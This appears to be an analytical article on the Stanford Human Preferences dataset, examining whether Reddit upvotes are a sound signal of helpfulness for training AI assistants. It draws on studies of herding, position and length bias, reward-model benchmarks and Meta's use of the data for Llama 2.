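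Scores of 54 and 52 give a target of 0.51, so that pair can stay in the data with little effect on the model. But the formula treats the scores as votes for one comment over the other, when Reddit readers vote on each comment separately. The two explanations of one-eyed depth perception, with scores of 3,264 and 35, get a target of 0.99, although much of that gap probably came from the higher-scoring comment's position on the page.

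Another 2024 method, margin matching preference optimization (MMPO), also sets softer targets for closer pairs. Its developers trained models with it on a filtered subset of 55,000 SHP pairs, according to Hugging Face.

Any such conversion involves arbitrary choices, as jasonyux's *SHP_reformatted* shows. This copy keeps every pair and converts votes to a scale with a maximum of 10. A chosen comment starts at 5 and reaches 10 once its score passes 78, which about a tenth of the data exceeds. The rejected comment gets the chosen one's mark minus the amount by which the score ratio exceeds 1. In the raspberry pair, the comments get 10 and 8.95. The weaker explanation of depth perception has 35 points but gets 0 because of the comment it was paired with.

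### SHP-2 against other datasets

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares SHP-2 with other preference datasets. Yizhong Wang, one of the paper's authors, also helped create SHP. The researchers used DPO to train a separate copy of one language model, TÜLU 2 13B, on each of 14 datasets, and tested each copy on 11 benchmarks. For SHP-2, they used 500,000 randomly selected pairs.

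| Training data | Pairs | Coding | Truthfulness | Instruction following | Average of six categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 45.1 | 56.6 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| SHP-2 | 500,000 | 40.3 | 62.2 | 45.6 | 56.9 |
| StackExchange | 500,000 | 39.6 | 67.4 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
| HelpSteer | 9,270 | 46.5 | 60.3 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| HH-RLHF | 158,530 | 43.6 | 65.6 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 60,908 | 45.9 | 69.3 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

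Training on half a million pairs from SHP-2 left the average score almost unchanged. The truthfulness score rose by 5.6 points, the coding score fell by 4.8, and the other scores changed less. UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rated machine-written responses on several separate qualities, raised the average by 4.2 points with an eighth as many pairs. HelpSteer, whose human raters also scored separate qualities, did better than SHP-2 with fewer than 10,000 pairs.

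Ivison and colleagues think the quality of the judgements matters more than the quality of the responses. When they trained on subsets of UltraFeedback with responses only from strong models, only from middling ones or only from weak ones, the average scores were all between 57.3 and 58.1. This suggests that SHP-2's weakness is its vote-based labels, although the experiment didn't include human-written responses.

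The comparison is not a fair test of SHP-2 at its best. Ivison and colleagues describe no filter for score ratio or limit on pairs per post, and they trained for three epochs on every dataset. SHP-2 also includes StackExchange pairs in which both responses have negative scores, and the labels on those pairs are unreliable. Careful filtering might have improved the result, but anyone who trains on the data as published can expect a similar one.

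The training method may account for some of the loss in coding. Ivison and colleagues didn't try PPO with SHP-2, but they compared it with DPO on 60,908 pairs from the separate StackExchange dataset. The coding score was 42.4 with DPO and 46.4 with PPO, which was slightly above the starting model. All of these results come from one family of models based on Llama 2, and much stronger models have appeared since.

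Evaluating a model with SteamSHP costs less than running 11 benchmarks. SteamSHP's makers recommend it both for evaluating generated text and as a reward model. But if someone trains a language model on SHP and then measures the improvement with SteamSHP, the test is circular, because both models learned from the same votes. If Reddit users upvote jokes, the language model will learn to joke and SteamSHP will score the jokes highly. A higher score would confirm that the training worked as intended, but determining whether the answers had become more helpful would require human judges or an evaluator trained on different data.

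## Whether an upvote measures helpfulness

Training on Reddit votes can make an assistant helpful only if scores reflect readers' own opinions, readers vote based on helpfulness, and people want much the same from an assistant as from a Reddit comment. Researchers have tested each of these assumptions, though often on data other than SHP.

### Whether voters think for themselves

Reddit displays scores while people are still voting, so a reader may upvote a comment partly because others already have. *Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP)* warns that this herding may make the labels differ from those that independent votes would have produced. It cites a randomised experiment by Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor, published in *Science* in 2013.

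The researchers ran the experiment on a news site that works much like Reddit but that they could not name for legal reasons. MIT News reports that they randomly manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months. A fake upvote made the next person to see the comment 32% more likely to upvote it and raised the comment's final rating by 25% on average. Fake downvotes also attracted more downvotes, but other readers corrected them with upvotes, and the two effects cancelled out.

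At least part of a fake upvote's effect comes from changing voters' opinions rather than attracting more generous voters. *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013) explains that the team could check this because they observed the same users repeatedly. They found little sign that different kinds of people voted, but the share of upvotes rose within groups of users. Upvotes led to more upvotes on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on those about IT, economics, fun or general news. Most of SHP's forums deal with practical or technical questions, so herding may be weaker there, although changemyview is full of political argument.

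A similar experiment on Reddit gave nearly the opposite result. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, had a program pick a new comment from a rising post every two minutes and give it an upvote, a downvote or nothing. Four days later, the upvoted comments did not score significantly higher on average than the untouched ones, while the downvoted comments scored 37.4% lower. The researchers suspect that one early downvote can hide a comment in a large thread, because Reddit shows only the top 200 comments by default. If this also happened in SHP's threads, a good comment that received one early downvote could be the rejected comment in several pairs.

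The 37.4% figure calls for some caution. The paper gives the number of comments as 128,316 in one place and 96,486 in another, and the larger number counts the downvoted group twice. A more serious problem is that each treatment was supposed to be equally likely, yet 35,704 comments were upvoted and only 28,952 were left untouched. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large. The groups probably lost comments at different rates, which would weaken the comparison.

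SHP's makers credit Greg Stoddard with pointing out the herding problem to them, but his research is fairly encouraging about Reddit. *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (Stoddard, 2015) tracked the votes and page positions of articles on five subreddits and on Hacker News, a similar site for technology news, every ten minutes for about two weeks. It used a statistical model to separate the votes an article owed to its position, age and existing score from those it owed to its "quality", meaning the score it would get if every article had the same number of readers and nobody could see the votes. Mediocre articles rarely became popular, and the correlation between estimated quality and actual score ranged from 0.54 in worldnews to 0.75 in todayilearned on Reddit, and was 0.80 on Hacker News.

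But these articles had all received a reasonable amount of attention. Of about 5,000 articles submitted to Hacker News in that period, only 1,500 reached the main ranking, and Stoddard could not estimate the quality of those that readers ignored. The study also covers articles rather than comments.

In *GuessTheKarma*, Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues (2018) compared Reddit scores with the preferences of people who couldn't see the scores. Players of an online game saw two images from the same subreddit and chose the one they preferred. About 50 people judged each of 400 pairs. The majority preferred the image with the higher Reddit score in 68% of pairs, and in almost 90% when one image was in the top 5% of its subreddit and the other in the bottom half. This supports the advice of SHP's makers to train on pairs with a high score ratio, because a large difference in scores is a much better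 guide to preference than a small one. But a ratio of 2 is a weaker requirement than a gap between the top 5% and the bottom half, since both comments may still be near the bottom of the thread.

Individual players agreed with Reddit much less often than the majority did. A single player's preference matched the higher score only 54% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Taste in pictures probably varies more than opinions about cooking advice, so the figure for SHP may well be higher. Even so, a label can reflect a group's preference fairly well and still predict an individual's poorly.

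Reddit users also vote on posts they haven't read. Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017), in *Consumers and Curators*, logged the activity of 309 volunteers for a year and found that they opened neither the content nor the comments before voting on 73% of the 41,540 posts they rated. This is less of a problem for SHP because its labels come from votes on comments, and the text of a comment is normally on the screen when someone votes on it. Voters have to open the thread to see the comments, though they may skim a long one.

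### Position and length on StackExchange

Voters on StackExchange, which supplies much of SHP-2, also seem to take shortcuts. In *The Myopia of Crowds*, Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2016) analysed votes in 250 of the site's communities. An answer's position on the page and its share of all the words written in reply to the question were among the best predictors of whether it would get the next vote. Both became more important as the number of answers grew. An answer's absolute length had a slightly negative effect, which suggests that voters notice the answer that takes up the most room rather than valuing length itself. Voters also became more likely to choose an answer once the asker had accepted it, although its text had not changed.

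Good answers tend to be near the top and may need more words, so this kind of analysis can't fully separate shortcuts from good judgement, but an experiment can. In *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2019) took questions from a StackExchange site for English learners and paid people online to pick the most correct answer. The answers were in random order, and some participants also saw made-up scores, with the highest at the top. These participants chose an answer from the top half of the page 58% of the time when there were two answers and 68% when there were eight. If neither order nor scores had influenced them, both figures would have been about 50%.

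In the same experiment, once the researchers averaged over all the positions in which an answer appeared, the answers popular with people who saw scores were largely the same as those popular with people who didn't, with a correlation of 0.80 for questions with eight answers. People do share opinions about which answers are better, and the page layout distorts those opinions without erasing them. On a real forum, though, most readers see the comments in much the same order, so the distortion doesn't average out however many people vote.

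### What readers upvote

Even independent votes might not be votes for helpfulness. In the raspberry pair, the losing comment has a score of 166 although it doesn't help with the seeds. It hopes that an unnamed woman gets nice photos of the stains on her dress. The comment may have made more sense to the people who upvoted it, because the post links to a picture that isn't included in the text used to train a language model. Unhelpful comments can evidently be popular, but this pair still trains a model to prefer the more helpful comment, because the one about the enzyme scored higher.

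Stanford NLP demonstrates SteamSHP-Large, a model that predicts helpfulness, with an odd example. It uses a post from someone who ordered five pounds of limes and received 50. One response advises freezing the juice and zest in small quantities. The other is "Lime marmalade lol", and the model picks it. Marmalade is a reasonable use for a lot of limes, and some readers might prefer the idea, but the reply gives no detail and sounds like a joke. One example can't establish that the model has learned to favour jokes.

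*Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tries to measure what voters respond to. It compares preferred and rejected answers from the askacademia part of SHP-2 on a range of qualities, most of them judged by GPT-4o. Each quality's score is the number of pairs in which the preferred answer had more of it, minus the number in which it had less, divided by the total, so scores run from −1 to 1. The two highest scores were for addressing the core question (0.248) and giving useful extra information (0.193).

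One would hope to see these qualities at the top, but their link to votes is weak. Ignoring ties, a value of 0.248 means that the preferred answer addressed the question better in about 62% of pairs. In a dataset of summaries compared by paid workers, the strongest factor reached 0.596. Some of the difference may come from GPT-4o's errors in judging the answers, and academics asking for career advice are only one of Reddit's many audiences. But no other quality explains the votes better, so much of why people upvote askacademia comments remains unexplained.

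Length is a strong clue to the label. According to *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, always guessing that voters preferred the longer comment would be right about 67% of the time in a sample of 5,000 SHP test pairs. The equivalent figure is 61% for HH-RLHF and 59% for WebGPT, a set of comparisons between machine-written answers. SteamSHP-XL gets 72.8% on a somewhat different set of SHP test pairs. Much of its accuracy could therefore come from favoring longer comments, although nobody has shown that it does.

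Longer answers are often more helpful, so a preference for length isn't necessarily a mistake, but the timing rule may exaggerate it. A detailed answer takes longer to write and therefore tends to arrive later, and in SHP only the later comment can win. If a short answer outscored a long one, it would usually be the earlier of the two, so the rule would discard the pair. This might help explain why length alone predicted the preferred comment so much less accurately on DialogRPT's Reddit pairs (53.1%), where either comment could win. The two datasets also cover different forums and years, so being sure would require a comparison on the same threads. Anyone training on SHP can reduce the problem by balancing the pairs so that the shorter comment wins about as often as the longer one. Comparing only comments of nearly equal length would discard too much data, since just 400 of the 5,000 sampled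 pairs had lengths in the same ten-word range.

Standards for a good comment also vary between forums. Voters in changemyview may reward a clever argument, while those in askculinary may reward a practical cooking tip. For *ComPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) built ComPRed, a dataset of preferences from many subreddits. Giving a language model the name of the subreddit each preference came from improved its answers, and giving it random subreddit names made them worse. SHP names the forum for every pair, so users can give a model this information too. A model trained on all 18 forums without their names has to learn an average of their tastes, which may not suit any of them.

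### Accuracy, harm and who votes

SHP's makers warn that the preferred comment isn't necessarily the more factual one, and that most comments cite no sources. They mention askhistorians as an exception because its moderators expect citations, but that subreddit supplies less than 1% of the pairs. Voters on a medical or legal question often can't tell whether an answer is correct, so they may upvote a confident mistake. But training on SHP-2 raised the truthfulness score of the model that Ivison and colleagues tested, which suggests that votes don't generally favour falsehoods.

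The makers also advise against using SHP to teach a model to avoid harm. They chose well-moderated forums with rules against harassment and bigotry, so the data contains few examples of what a model should avoid, though some discriminatory or harmful language remains. For SHP's intended purpose, moderation is a strength because it removes many comments that would otherwise need filtering.

Reddit's users are disproportionately male and from developed, Western, English-speaking countries, according to Pew Research Center surveys cited by SHP's makers. Those who vote are an even narrower group. In the year-long study of 309 volunteers, Glenski and colleagues found that for about half of them, votes made up less than 1% of their activity. A high score on SHP's forums may represent hundreds of people, while each label in HH-RLHF comes from a single worker, but adding more voters of the same kind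 doesn't make the group more representative. SteamSHP's makers say that HH-RLHF's crowdworkers are unrepresentative too.

### From Reddit comments to an AI assistant

Meta provided the most direct test of whether Reddit preferences carry over to an assistant. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta trained the Llama 2 chat models. The data for their reward models included 74,882 pairs from SHP, about a fifth of SHP. These pairs made up less than 3% of about 2.9 million comparisons, roughly half of which came from Meta's own annotators.

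Meta tested its reward model for helpfulness against SteamSHP-XL:

| Reward model | Accuracy on SHP | Accuracy on Meta's helpfulness test |
|---|---|---|
| SteamSHP-XL | 75.7% | 52.8% |
| Meta's helpfulness model | 80.0% | 63.2% |

SteamSHP-XL did well on Reddit comments but was barely better than guessing at predicting which of two chatbot replies Meta's annotators preferred. The second task is harder for any model, as Meta's own result shows. Two replies from similar chatbots are usually both fluent and on topic, whereas one of two Reddit comments may be a joke or ignore the question. SteamSHP-XL probably relied on differences that are common on Reddit but rare between chatbot replies. Meta's model also had an advantage because it was trained on judgements from the same annotators as the test data.

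The result for Meta's model is more favourable to SHP. The model predicted Reddit preferences better than SteamSHP-XL did while also learning what Meta's annotators preferred, so the two kinds of preference can't be fundamentally at odds. Meta started with open datasets such as SHP while it was still collecting its own comparisons. It kept them afterwards because it saw no sign that they made the reward model worse at its main task, and it thought they might help the model generalise. Meta didn't report the effect of removing SHP alone. SHP was such a small share of the data that it could have been useful, useless or slightly harmful without making a visible difference.

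Results from RewardBench, a 2024 benchmark for reward models, are consistent with Meta's test. Both SteamSHP models chose the better reply in about 85% of its ordinary chat comparisons, where the difference in quality tends to be large. On a harder set, in which the worse reply often looks polished but doesn't do what the user asked, they chose correctly less than half the time. Scoring below chance means they systematically favored something in the worse replies, and length or a confident style is an obvious candidate. The SteamSHP models are small and date from early 2023, which explains some of the poor result, and a stronger model trained on the same pairs might do better.

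People may also want an assistant to write differently from a Reddit user. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, from September 2026, used SHP to study how preference training affects a model's resemblance to human writers. The researchers took 17,096 answers from the explainlikeimfive forum and trained two chat models, from the Qwen and Llama families, to imitate them. In one version, every answer to a question counted equally. In others, popular answers counted for more. An answer one standard deviation above the average rank got about 2.7 times the weight of an average one. They also tried favouring unpopular answers, and repeated everything with StackExchange data.

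Giving more weight to popular answers made the models better at predicting which new answers people would prefer, but worse at predicting what people would write. Giving more weight to unpopular answers, or shuffling the weights among the answers at random, also made them worse at predicting what people would write. Any uneven weighting moves a model away from the full range of human answers, so this decline isn't evidence against Reddit's taste in particular. DPO had a similar effect on models that had first learned to imitate the human answers. It made them favour the preferred comments more strongly and assign a lower probability to human answers in general.

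Losing some of the variety in Reddit comments may be acceptable for an assistant. The typical Reddit answer is shorter and less thorough than people expect from a chatbot, and few users want a reply that captures the full variety of an internet forum. But training on the preferences would be a mistake for a researcher who wants to simulate how people respond to a question. Imitating all of the comments equally would work better.
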